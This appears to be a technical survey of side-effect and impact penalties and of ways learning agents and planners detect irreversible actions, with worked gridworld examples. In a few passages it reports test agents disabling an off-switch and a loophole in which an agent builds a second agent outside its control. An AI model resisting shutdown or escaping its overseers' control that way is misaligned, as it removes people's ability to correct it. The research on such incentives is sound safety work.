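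This measure gives every irreversible action the maximum score of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to avoid breaking the next ninety-nine. It also fails in the gridworld where a box blocks the way. Both routes are irreversible, so they get the same score, and the agent takes the shorter one, which wedges the box in a corner.

Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states:

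d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(ρ(s′, y) − ρ(s, y), 0),

where the sum runs over every state y and |S| is the number of states. Only losses count, so making one state easier to reach does not make up for putting another out of reach. Wedging the box in the corner now scores higher than pushing it right, because it rules out every state with the box anywhere else.

The world with two vases shows how the formula works. Suppose both vases are whole, the agent breaks the first, and the baseline is the state had it done nothing. With γ = 0.9:

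| State y | ρ from "both whole" | ρ from "first broken" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| both whole | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| only the first broken | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| only the second broken | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| both broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |

The losses add up to 1.9, and dividing by the four states gives a score of 0.475. Without discounting, both losses are 1 and the score is 0.5. When only the agent acts and each action has one possible result, the undiscounted score relative to doing nothing is the share of all states that the agent can no longer reach.

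### Attainable utility preservation

*Towards a New Impact Measure* (Turner, 2018) proposed measuring changes in the agent's ability to pursue goals of any kind, not just its ability to reach particular states. Using up resources makes most other goals harder, while gaining power makes most of them easier, and the proposal treats both as impact.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, turned this into a penalty that a learning agent can compute. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most discounted reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty adds up the changes compared with doing nothing, written ∅:

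penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent's reward becomes r(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅). Dividing by the total auxiliary value the agent could achieve after doing nothing keeps the penalty on the same scale in different worlds. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, so all the auxiliary values fall to zero and the fraction is 1. Finishing the task then gives a reward of 1 − λ, so an agent with λ above 1 never finishes. They used λ = 0.67 by default.

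The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything the designers want. Turner and colleagues gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1 for each goal, and five goals were enough in their small worlds. They reason that a broken machine makes most goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designers failed to specify.

This penalty counts gains as well as losses, mainly to keep the agent from preventing its own shutdown. If someone is about to switch the agent off, doing nothing would leave it unable to achieve anything. Disabling the switch would be a gain by comparison, so a penalty on losses alone would allow it. But counting gains also discourages improvements to the world, as Krakovna and colleagues note. Naiff and Goel also describe a loophole in which an agent that must not gain abilities itself could build a second agent outside its control and let that one gain them.

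### Sushi, vases and baselines

The baseline s′ can be any of three states:

- The starting state is the state of the world when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since then.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

Krakovna and colleagues tested all three baselines in gridworlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a diner, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent has to reach a goal square, and knocking the dish off the belt makes the trip no faster or slower. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent incurs a penalty once the sushi is gone, even if the diner ate it. The agent therefore knocked the sushi off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. On a scale from 0 (undesired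 behaviour) to 1 (desired), an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, while agents using relative reachability or attainable utility with this baseline scored 0. With either inaction baseline, the sushi also disappears in the comparison world, and the agents scored close to 1.

The cruder unreachability measure passed this test even with the starting state as its baseline, but only because the belt keeps moving. Nothing the agent does can restore the starting state, so the penalty is always at its maximum. On AXRP, Krakovna called this an artefact of the gridworld.

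The inaction baseline has a different fault. In another gridworld, a vase on the belt will fall off and break unless the agent removes it, and the agent earns a reward for doing so. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the agent is still penalized for the intact vase after it collects the reward. It can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting. The stepwise baseline avoids this because once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing keeps it safe.

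Relative reachability with discounting did as follows:

| Baseline | Sushi on a belt | Vase on a belt | Box in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| starting state | takes it from the diner | rescues it | keeps it movable |
| inaction | leaves it | rescues it, then lets it break | keeps it movable |
| stepwise inaction | leaves it | rescues it | keeps it movable |

Krakovna and colleagues chose the best of eight penalty strengths for each measure, using a performance score hidden from the agent. The failures are convincing because none of the eight strengths fixed them, but the successes are less convincing because a designer outside a gridworld would have no such score to help choose the strength.

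Stepwise baselines by themselves also miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, doing nothing would not save it. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which simulates what happens after the agent acts and after it does nothing, assuming no further action in either case. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that such a rollout evaluates a jump as if the agent could not move its legs to land. They add that doing nothing is sometimes dangerous, as when the agent is driving on a motorway.

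### Future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, started from the question of why side effects matter at all. Their answer is that someone may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards, such as putting flowers in the vase. So the agent earns a bonus for the future tasks it could still do:

bonus(s) = β D(s) Σ F(i) ρ(s, gᵢ),

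where gᵢ is the goal state of task i and F(i) is the probability of that task. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise. Krakovna and colleagues made every state an equally likely goal. If the only possible future task is to return to the starting state, the bonus becomes a plain reward for reversibility.

On its own, the bonus again gives the agent a reason to interfere. Suppose someone will eat a dish of sushi unless the agent steps in. Tasks with or without sushi are possible while it is there, but only tasks without it are possible once it has been eaten. In a two-state example of this form, Krakovna and colleagues show that the agent gains by interfering whenever F(sushi) > (1 − γ) F(no sushi). With γ = 0.9, the agent would let someone eat the sushi only if tasks without it were at least ten times as likely as tasks with it.

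They remove this incentive with a reference agent that has done nothing since the start. For each future task, the real agent gets its reward only when both agents have reached the goal, so it gains nothing from keeping a task possible that would have become impossible anyway. If each action has one possible result, the real agent is n steps from the goal and the reference agent is m steps away, the reward is min(γⁿ, γᵐ). Relative reachability would instead charge the agent

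max(γᵐ − γⁿ, 0) = γᵐ − min(γⁿ, γᵐ).

The agent cannot influence γᵐ, so earning the reward is equivalent to avoiding the penalty. In the two-vase world with γ = 0.9, breaking one vase lowers the average reward from 0.9025 to 0.4275, a difference of 0.475, as before.

This equivalence fails when events are random. Suppose a person has a 10% chance of walking in and knocking over a vase. The agent should not stop the person when this happens, and should not break the vase when it doesn't. So the measure should compare the outcome with what would have happened on that occasion, not with an average over all occasions. Krakovna and colleagues can hold the random events fixed in a simulator, but say it is unclear how to do this elsewhere.

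All three measures, with d as a penalty, share one form:

d(s, s′) = Σ wₓ f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s)),

where Vₓ(s) is how well the agent could do on goal x from state s.

| Measure | Goals x | Weights wₓ | Function f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | reaching each state | 1/|S| | losses only |
| Attainable utility | chosen or random rewards | equal, then scaled | gains and losses |
| Future tasks, without chance | reaching each goal state | F(i) | losses only |

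The 2020 paper also changed the choice of baseline. In its main example, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so leaving the door open adds no penalty. The reference agent never opened the door, so comparing the real agent with it gives the real agent a reason to close the door. On AXRP, Krakovna said that the stepwise baseline no longer seemed a good idea.

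Returning to the inaction baseline reintroduces the problem of an agent that rescues a vase and then breaks it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the task reward to prevent this, by rewarding the agent for every moment the vase is intact rather than once for the rescue. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no clear finished state to reward, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. They also worry that a reward high enough to prevent offsetting could lead the agent to ignore side effects of the finished state. They consider the problem unsolved, and none of the later work described here solves it.

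### Results in larger tests

The 2020 experiments compared these bonuses in five gridworlds. In the last two, an agent has to collect either two coins with two boxes in its way or three coins with three boxes in its way. The coins vanish when the agent takes them, so the task itself is irreversible. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode, except for the sushi gridworld, where it gives the average number of interferences.

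| Added reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| future tasks, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| future tasks with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| the same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding a return to the start was useless whenever the task required something irreversible. The exact future-tasks method worked in every world small enough for it to run. The neural network could handle the largest world but failed to prevent about a third of the side effects.

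Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in five gridworlds, four of them from other researchers' earlier work. Their full method passed all five, while relative reachability failed two. The relative reachability agent disabled an off-switch because its penalty counted only losses, and it put a rescued vase back on the belt because it used the inaction baseline. They expect relative reachability to pass all five if it uses their baseline and also counts gains, so the results are better evidence about those two choices than about whether to measure reachability or reward.

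A simpler version of their own method, which looked only one step ahead, also disabled the off-switch. An agent that waits one step can still disable the switch on the next, so disabling it now appears to gain only one step of activity. With their discount of 0.996 and a single auxiliary goal of staying switched on, the penalty would be 1 instead of 250. The full method, which simulated several steps of waiting, did not disable the switch.

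*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reports a harder test in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living cells grow and die according to fixed rules. The game has billions of states, far too many to compute reachability between all pairs. Turner and colleagues trained a network to compress what the agent saw during random exploration into one number, and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. Across four tasks, side effects fell to between 28% and about 75% of what the same learning algorithm caused without a penalty. In the most chaotic task they fell to 39%, and the agent also earned 11% more reward.

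A cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state prevented more side effects in two of the three static tasks and did about as well in the other. But in the chaotic task, the agent with that penalty wandered and usually earned nothing. The researchers tested each agent on the levels it had trained on, which was easier for both methods than real use would be. With a strong enough penalty, the attainable-utility agent stopped moving.

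The most recent evaluation, in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (May 2026), replaced the auxiliary values with ratings from several overseers. The resulting penalty substantially reduced ethical violations in MACHIAVELLI, a game-based test, while preserving reward.

### The same small worlds, scored both ways

The two approaches are easy to compare in the small worlds. Each score below is relative reachability with doing nothing as the baseline, and each order test pairs the scored action with the other action named.

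The six arrangements of three cards form a ring, since each is one swap away from two others. From ABC, two arrangements are one swap away, two are two swaps away and one is three swaps away. Swapping positions 1 and 2 takes the agent one step closer to three arrangements and one step further from the other three (ABC, ACB and CAB). With γ = 0.9, the reachability of those last three falls by a total of (1 − 0.9) + (0.9 − 0.81) + (0.81 − 0.729) = 0.271, which averages about 0.045 over all six arrangements. Without discounting there is no loss, because every arrangement stays reachable. By the same reasoning, a step around a ring of twelve squares scores (1 − 0.9⁶)/12, or about 0.039.

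In the letter example, the agent starts with only the original. The four states "original only", "original and copy", "copy only" and "nothing" are 0, 1, 2 and 1 steps away. After burning the letter, the agent can reach only "nothing". With a discount factor of 0.9, the losses for the other three states are 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, and averaging over all four states gives a score of about 0.68, or 0.75 without discounting. After copying the letter, the agent can still reach every state, but "original only" and "nothing" are each one step further away, so the score is (0.1 + 0.09)/4, or about 0.048.

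The score for copying depends heavily on whether the agent can discard the copy. If it can't, copying permanently rules out "original only" and "nothing", and the losses become 1 + 0.9.

| Action | No discount | Discount 0.9 | Order test |
|---|---|---|---|
| step clockwise on the ring | 0 | 0.039 | no difference (with a step back) |
| swap two cards | 0 | 0.045 | difference (with the other swap) |
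| break one of two vases | 0.5 | 0.475 | no difference (with breaking the other) |
| burn the only letter | 0.75 | 0.68 | difference (with copying) |
| copy the letter | 0 | 0.048 | difference (with burning) |
| copy it, with no way to discard | 0.5 | 0.475 | difference (with burning) |

The undiscounted scores separate the reversible actions from the permanent ones exactly, while the order test wrongly flags the cards and misses the vases. With discounting, even a step around the ring gets a nonzero score, so a designer has to use the size of the score to tell permanent changes from temporary ones. That is easy here because no score falls between 0.05 and 0.47.

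The reachability penalty for breaking one vase shrinks as the number of vases grows. With n vases, it is ½ × ((1 + γ)/2)ⁿ⁻¹. For a hundred vases and γ = 0.9, that is about 0.003, much less than the penalty for swapping two cards. In most of the possible states, about half the vases are broken, and those states are so many steps away that losing access to them adds little to the penalty. The penalty's strength would therefore need adjusting for each room.

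Turning the discount off fixes this but exposes another problem. Breaking k vases out of a hundred then gets a penalty of 1 − (½)ᵏ relative to leaving them all whole, which is 0.5 for one vase and just under 1 for all hundred. Unlike the unreachability measure, relative reachability does penalize breaking a second vase, but it penalizes each one half as much as the one before. The vases' owner would probably not agree that breaking all hundred is only twice as bad as breaking one.

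### Which action is at fault?

An order test gives one result for a pair of actions, so it can show that copying and burning interact but not which one does the damage. Relative reachability gives burning 0.75 and copying 0, so it identifies burning as the damaging action. Its scores also depend on timing. Once a copy exists, the undiscounted score for burning the original falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

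Burning the only letter makes three states unreachable, and order accounts for only one of them. Even if burning commuted with every other action, 0.5 of the 0.75 score would remain. With the vases, none of the score comes from order, so the order test detects nothing.

One advantage of the order test is that it needs no separate baseline, so nobody has to decide what should have happened. In the sushi world, the belt moves while the agent waits, so a tester can try each of the agent's moves before and after waiting. Walking around away from the belt commutes with waiting. The test detects knocking the dish off as interference because the order matters: if the agent waits first, the dish has moved on.

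Checking order also flags taking the vase off the belt, for the same reason. It flags both opening and closing the front door, because neither action commutes with waiting while the wind blows. Penalising order-dependence would therefore discourage an agent from correcting a mistake as well as from making one.

Undiscounted relative reachability has the opposite gap, since it doesn't penalize side effects the agent could undo. With an inaction baseline, it gives the agent no reason to take the sushi. But if the agent could put the dish back on the belt, the measure wouldn't discourage taking it either, because every state would still be reachable. If the agent did take the dish, the diner would go hungry unless the agent had some other reason to return it.

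### Cost and worth

Checking order takes less computation than relative reachability because it only looks at states within two steps of the current one. With ten cards in a row, there are nine swaps of neighbours, and testing all 36 pairs of swaps from one arrangement takes 144 steps. Scoring a single swap by relative reachability requires the distances from two arrangements to all 3,628,800 possible arrangements, and scoring every swap from every arrangement requires about 13 trillion distances. For twenty vases, the order test needs only 190 pairs, but it would miss every breakage because breaking two vases in either order gives the same result.

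Sampling goals reduces the computation required. Krakovna and colleagues used ten possible future tasks at a time, and Turner and colleagues needed only one auxiliary reward in SafeLife. But an agent that checks only some goals can miss a loss that affects only the others.

Schimpf and Fluri argue in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* that all three methods have to learn what is achievable by exploring, so they offer little protection when the agent first acts in the real world. They also argue that prediction errors build up, especially in the future tasks method, which has to simulate the reference agent from the beginning. They offer no experiments, but their point about errors favours order tests, which need to predict only two steps. But an order test still has to carry out or simulate the dangerous action.

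Both approaches struggle in a chaotic world, where small disturbances grow. Lindner and colleagues note that everything the agent does there leads far from the baseline, so a strong penalty keeps it from acting and a weak one allows real damage. Running the same actions in two different orders would also produce widely different results if a tester waited long enough before comparing them.

Neither approach accounts for the value of the states. If the agent can't discard a copy, relative reachability gives copying a letter the same score as breaking one of two vases, because each makes two of the four states unreachable. Lindner and colleagues give a more serious example, in which an AI running a chemical plant under a penalty on the total mass of waste would choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste.

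Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. For someone who cares only about having a copy of the letter, the two states with a copy would each get a weight of ½ and the other two would get 0. With these weights and no discounting, copying scores 0, even if nobody can discard the copy, and burning the only original scores 1. There is a separate dispute about whether anyone can choose such weights for a realistic world without first working out most of what people value.

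An order test has no sum to weight, so the tester can only choose which differences between the two end states to count. Even a perfect choice would not help with the vases, because both orders lead to the same end state.

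## How do learning agents recognise irreversible actions?

Most learning agents recognise an irreversible action from experience, by detecting that the state before it never comes back. Some methods look for this pattern in recordings of past behaviour, some have the agent practise undoing its own actions, and some ask a person which states are dead ends. Planning programs can instead work out whether an action is reversible from a description of what each action does. None of these methods swaps the order of two actions.

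| Method | Input | Training signal | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| time-order classifier | pairs of observations from one run | which came first | a score for each action | flags changes that the agent could reverse but seldom does |
| rising potential | runs by a random agent | which states tend to come later | a number for each state | treats a ticking clock as damage |
| reset policy | the agent's attempts to return to the start | a reward for getting back | an estimate of whether it can get back | has to make a mistake before it can avoid it |
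| stuck-state classifier | visited states | a person's labels | a decision to ask for help | mistakes an unfamiliar trap for a safe state |
| planner | a description of every action | none | an undo plan, or a proof that none exists | inherits any gap in the description |

### Putting states in time order

In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to put pairs of observations in time order. If whole vases always come before broken ones in an agent's experience, breaking a vase is probably irreversible.

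An action's degree of reversibility at a state s is the agent's chance of returning to s after taking the action, if it then behaves in the way that makes returning most likely. The action is reversible if this chance is 1 and irreversible if it is 0. When every action has only one possible result, the degree is always 0 or 1, and the definition matches the one used so far.

This quantity is hard to compute, so they estimate an easier one. Let ψ(x, y) be the chance that y comes later than x when we pick one visit to each at random from the same run. The time-order score of an action a at s is the average of ψ(s′, s) over the states s′ that a can lead to. It measures how often the old state comes later than the new one. A score of 0 means this never happens, and ½ means neither state tends to come first.

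Their main theorem is that

score ≥ ½ × (the chance that this agent, behaving as usual, returns to s).

A score below 0.1 therefore means the agent has less than a 20% chance of returning. A truly irreversible action always scores 0, since the old state can never come after the new one. With exact scores and a full view of the state, the method would catch every irreversible action in its data, so its only errors would be false alarms.

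The theorem concerns one agent's behaviour, and another agent might be able to undo actions that the first does not. A second result covers all agents, provided that the recorded agent takes every action with probability greater than some ρ. An action that can be undone in K further steps then scores at least ρᴷ/2. This bound is too small to be useful when K is large. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, Grinsztajn and colleagues show a push against a wall that takes at least 17 moves to undo. If the recorded agent picks among four moves at random, only a score below about 3 in 100 billion would rule out a 17-move undo.

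Grinsztajn and colleagues train a network, without human labels, to tell which of two shuffled observations from the same run came first. They use it in two ways. The exploration version subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward when a step looks too hard to reverse. The control version trains a second network to predict each action's reversibility score before the agent acts, and resamples the action until the score reaches a threshold. This effectively bans actions that score below the threshold, whereas a large enough reward can outweigh the exploration penalty.

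In their grass world, an agent earns a reward only for reaching a goal, and any grass it steps on turns brown permanently. A standard agent did not avoid the grass, while one with the exploration penalty learned to follow a stone path. With the control version and a threshold of 0.2, the agent spoiled no grass during training, though it learned more slowly. This result is slightly less impressive because the networks had first trained on recordings of a random agent, which must have trampled some grass for them to learn the effect.

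In Cartpole, an agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The exploration version reached the maximum of 200 steps with no reward except its own penalties. In a longer game of up to 50,000 steps, an agent that chose moves at random, with the control version rejecting some of them, kept the pole up almost indefinitely. Two standard learning algorithms lasted at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. Cartpole is a favourable test for the method, because the main way to lose is to let the pole fall, which is also what the agent can't reverse.

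Sokoban is a harder test because the agent has to distinguish pushes that make a level unsolvable from those that only make it harder. With the exploration penalty, a standard agent learned faster and consistently solved all 1,000 training levels.

The threshold matters a great deal when chance is involved. In another test, an agent moved at random near a cliff while gusts of wind pushed it towards the edge. The table shows how many steps it survived on average, out of 250:

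| Chance of a gust at each step | No moves rejected | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.1 | 250 | 250 |
| 0.1 | 29.2 | 56.0 | 248.5 |
| 0.4 | 10.4 | 12.5 | 250 |

The strict threshold did not hurt the agent's performance here because the agent only had to survive. In the grass world, thresholds above 0.4 kept the agent from ever reaching its goal.

### Two meanings of order

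A time-order classifier estimates whether one state always comes before another in the agent's experience, whereas an order test checks whether swapping two actions changes the result.

The classifier and the order test disagree about both the two vases and the three cards. "Both whole" always comes before "first broken", so breaking the first vase scores 0 and the classifier flags it. The order test misses it because the two breakages commute. If an agent keeps swapping cards at random, each arrangement is as likely to come before another as after it, so the classifier treats the swaps as reversible, while the order test shows a difference.

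These are the exact long-run scores for an agent that chooses its actions at random:

| Action | Time-order score | Order test |
|---|---|---|
| step clockwise on the ring | ½ | no difference (with a step back) |
| swap two cards | ½ | difference (with the other swap) |
| break one of two vases | 0 | no difference (with breaking the other) |
| burn the only letter | 0 | difference (with copying) |
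| copy the letter | ⅓ | difference (with burning) |

The time-order score is clearly better for detecting irreversibility. It also doesn't need a second run from the same starting state, because "before" and "after" both come from a single run.

The order test does better than a time-order classifier on side effects that aren't permanent, such as when an agent pushes the block along a ring. The classifier would give the push a score of about ½ and would not flag it, because in the long run the block is as likely to move back as forward.

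### The agent behind the data

Why does copying the letter score ⅓ rather than ½, when discarding the copy always undoes it? The score depends on what the agent in the recordings tends to do. Suppose that every run starts with only the original, and that at each step the agent copies with probability c, burns with probability b and discards with probability d. Until it burns the original, it moves between "original only" and "original and copy". In an average run, the number of pairs of visits with "original and copy" first is cd/b², and the number with "original only" first is c(1 − c)/b². The score for copying is the first number divided by the sum of both:

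d / (d + 1 − c) = d / (2d + b).

With equal probabilities, the score is ⅓. If the agent burns nine times as often as it discards, the score falls to 1/11, or about 0.09, and a threshold of 0.1 would class copying as irreversible. If it almost never burns, the score approaches ½. The score changes even though the environment and the way to undo copying are the same in all three cases.

Grinsztajn and colleagues acknowledge that if an agent always visits one place before another, the classifier will learn that the order is fixed, even if walking back is easy. They reduce this risk by training the classifier while the agent's behaviour is still changing, and by rewarding the agent for acting somewhat unpredictably.

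The classifier also can't tell a resting agent from a trapped one. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) points out that both produce a series of identical observations, which is the same forwards and backwards. So the classifier can flag the step into a trap, but it can't detect that the agent is trapped afterwards. Even so, *Learning to Undo* (2025) uses the classifier's score as its signal of reversibility in a method that rolls agents back.

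### A potential that rises with damage

In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) had earlier tried to capture the direction of time with a single number for each state. They trained a network h whose output tends to rise from each state to the next, with a penalty on large changes in h. State changes that happen equally often in both directions cancel out, so only one-way changes raise h.

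A case with two states shows how this works. Let D be the difference in h between them, p the share of moves between them that go forwards, and λ the strength of the penalty on D². The training maximises

(2p − 1)D − λD²,

which gives D = (2p − 1)/(2λ). If moves go both ways equally often, D is 0. If they only ever go forwards, D is 1/(2λ), the largest value it can take.

Rahaman and colleagues tested this in a seven-by-seven grid where stepping on a vase destroys it. The potential stayed level while the agent walked about and jumped by roughly the same amount each time it broke a vase. Breaking a hundred vases would therefore raise the potential about a hundred times as much as breaking one. Undiscounted relative reachability, by contrast, penalises each further breakage less than the last. The designer can subtract any rise in the potential from the agent's reward.

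The potential also rose sharply when a Sokoban agent pushed a box against a wall. It fell again if the agent moved the box away, so in effect it measures how unlikely a reversal is.

The potential depends on behaviour even more obviously than the time-order score does. Rahaman and colleagues give the example of someone who practises kintsugi, the Japanese art of mending broken pottery. In recordings of that person's work, broken pots come before whole ones, so p is below ½ and breaking a pot would lower the potential. To avoid this, they use recordings of a random agent, which is too unskilled to mend anything. But a random agent may never reach the parts of a complex world where the important mistakes happen.

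Three of their other experiments show the limits of the approach. When they added random noise to the state, the jumps were still visible. When they added a clock, whose progress is irreversible but not of interest, the potential rose steadily with it, although most of the jumps still showed. In Mountain-Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley, the potential was highest for a car at rest at the bottom. A good driver can get out of the valley, so the potential reflected what usually happens to a random driver rather than what is impossible to undo. Without friction, the car swung back and forth, and the potential was almost flat.

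### Practising the way back

More directly, an agent can try to undo what it did. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies together. The forward policy attempts the task, then the reset policy tries to return everything to the starting state. The reset policy is trained with a reward that is high near that state.

The reset policy also learns to predict how much of this reward it will collect. If the reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, the prediction is the chance of success. Before each step of the forward policy, the system checks this prediction and, if it is below a threshold, runs the reset policy instead. If the reset policy fails a set number of times, the system requests a manual reset.

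In a small gridworld with absorbing states, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. On a simulated task of pushing a puck to a target, the method needed half as many manual resets as ordinary training and eventually earned as much reward. A simulated running robot that could fall off a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets, and it ended up running better because it wasted less time at the bottom.

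The agent has to make cautious predictions about unfamiliar states, so Eysenbach and colleagues used 20 networks and compared their predictions. On the puck task, an agent with a single network failed to learn and still needed many resets.

Leave No Trace treats an action as irreversible if its reset policy hasn't yet learned to undo it, so the robot is permitted more actions as its resetting skill improves. This is a sensible definition for a robot that has to reset its own environment, but the system can't recognise a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. It also treats all manual resets as equally bad, though Eysenbach and colleagues note that breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

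"Back to the start" may also leave out changes to the robot's surroundings. For the running robot, the reset reward depends on its position, whether it is standing and how much effort it uses. If it had kicked over a vase on the way, it could still have earned the full reward. A designer who wants the robot to leave the vase alone has to think of the vase beforehand and include it in the reward.

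### Asking for help

An agent that is never reset will eventually get stuck if every step carries some risk of getting stuck. *REVERSAL-BENCH* calculates the chance that it has not yet got stuck by multiplying together its chances of avoiding this at each step. With a risk of 1 in 1,000 per step, that chance is about 37% after 1,000 steps and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000.

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained agents to call a person when they get stuck, so that nobody has to watch them. The person resets the world and labels some of the states the agent has visited as reversible or irreversible. A state is irreversible if the agent can't get back to the start from it. A classifier trained on these labels estimates the probability that the agent's current state is reversible, and the agent asks for help when the estimate is below 0.5. The reward for entering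 an irreversible state is lower than any the task can give.

Labelling a run requires few human judgements because an agent that gets stuck cannot recover. Every run therefore consists of a reversible part followed by an irreversible part, and the person only needs to find the boundary. If the state halfway through is reversible, the boundary comes later, and if not, it comes earlier. Halving the remaining stretch each time lets someone label a run of 100,000 steps by judging about 17 states.

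| Task | Labels used | Labels needed to judge every step |
|---|---|---|
| maze with trenches | 3,260 | 200,000 |
| putting a mug in its place | 1,021 | not compared |
| inserting a peg | 2,083 | not compared |
| running at a set speed | 8,748 | 3,000,000 |

The mug task took 80 interventions and the peg task 124, or roughly one for every 25,000 steps. Xie and colleagues also tested the reset policy of Eysenbach and colleagues and a version of the time-order classifier with a similar rule for asking for help, and both needed many more interventions. The comparison isn't quite even, since neither method had labels, but it suggests that a few thousand human judgements help more than a great deal of unlabelled experience.

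In the maze, the classifier correctly marked the route to the goal as reversible but marked everywhere else as stuck, including places the agent could easily leave. This helped by narrowing the search, but such a classifier would be useless for a second task in the same maze. Marking a trap as safe is worse, because the agent will then wait a long time before asking for help. This may happen if the agent first meets the trap late in training.

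Despite the paper's title, the agent asks for help after it believes it is already stuck. It may then act at random for a while before help arrives, to collect more examples of irreversible states. This improved learning in the maze, but it's hard to recommend in a kitchen, where random actions could cause damage.

### Working out an undo in advance

Planning programs don't need experience, because they start with a complete description of what must be true before each action and what the action changes. *Undoing the effects of action sequences* (Eiter, Erdem and Faber, 2008) looks for "reverse plans" that return an agent to the state it was in before it acted. This differs from ordinary planning because the state to return to is generally unknown. The paper proposes computing a library of reverse plans in advance, so that an agent can look one up when something goes wrong.

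Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, distinguished two kinds of reversible action. Some can be undone in every state, but the plan for undoing them may depend on the state. Others are "uniformly reversible", which means the same plan undoes them in every state. The paper also showed that checking reversibility is at least as hard as planning.

*Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (Chrpa, Faber and Morak, 2021) presents a shortcut for identifying a fixed undo, a single sequence of actions that reverses an action in every state where that action is possible. Suppose a truck carrying parcels drives from A to B along a one-way road, and other roads lead from B to C and from C to A. Driving from B through C to A is a fixed undo because it works wherever the parcels are. But if a truck can only enter an empty location, this undo fails whenever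 another truck is parked at C.

Their theorem generalises this. If an action changes only features that it also checks beforehand, it has a fixed undo exactly when some undo involves only the features it checks. This is because the action's requirements don't determine the values of any other features. An undo that requires C to be empty fails when C is full, and an undo that sets some other feature to a fixed value can't restore both of the values that feature might have had. A program can therefore ignore all other features when it searches for a fixed undo, which often makes the search much smaller.

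*Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) extends this work to actions with uncertain results. Checking whether an undo might work is about as hard as ordinary planning, while checking whether one is sure to work can take exponentially long. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) covers general rules such as "load a parcel onto a truck", for any parcel and any truck. No program can decide in every case whether such a rule is reversible, because the conditions on the starting state can be arbitrarily complicated. To check whether a fixed undo works from every state, though, it is enough to test the rule on one set of distinct objects.

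Undoing an action may also be possible but impractical. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) calls an action reversible within a budget k if a plan costing at most k can undo its results. It suggests that an agent built on a language model should consult a person before any action that can't be undone within an acceptable budget. This seems a better rule for an office assistant than the plain definition, which counts an action as reversible even if undoing it takes a month.

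### Can language-model agents tell?

An agent can learn from experience that an action is irreversible only if somebody has made the mistake at least once. A language model may already have learned from its training text that deleting an account is permanent, and designers can also write such knowledge as rules.

*WebOperator* (2025), an agent that uses websites, takes the second approach. It treats scrolling or ticking a checkbox as safe because these change only temporary state. It treats submitting a form or changing data on a server as destructive, and takes such actions only when necessary. The rule is cautious, since it classes saving a setting as destructive even if the user could change it back within seconds. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes sorting agents' actions into classes of reversibility.

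*POLAR* includes both approaches. For comparison, it has a language model read a proposed tool call and answer "reversible" or "irreversible", which leaves out partial or conditional reversibility. Its own method searches a table of relations between tools for a way to undo the call. A true inverse gets full credit, a compensation gets less depending on what it fails to restore, and an undo that works only within certain limits gets credit only while they hold.

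In a test from *GUI-Reflection* (2025), a model sees a screen before and after an action and chooses which of six operations would best restore the first screen. However, restoring the screen may not undo the action. For example, going back after sending a message brings up the previous screen but does not unsend the message.

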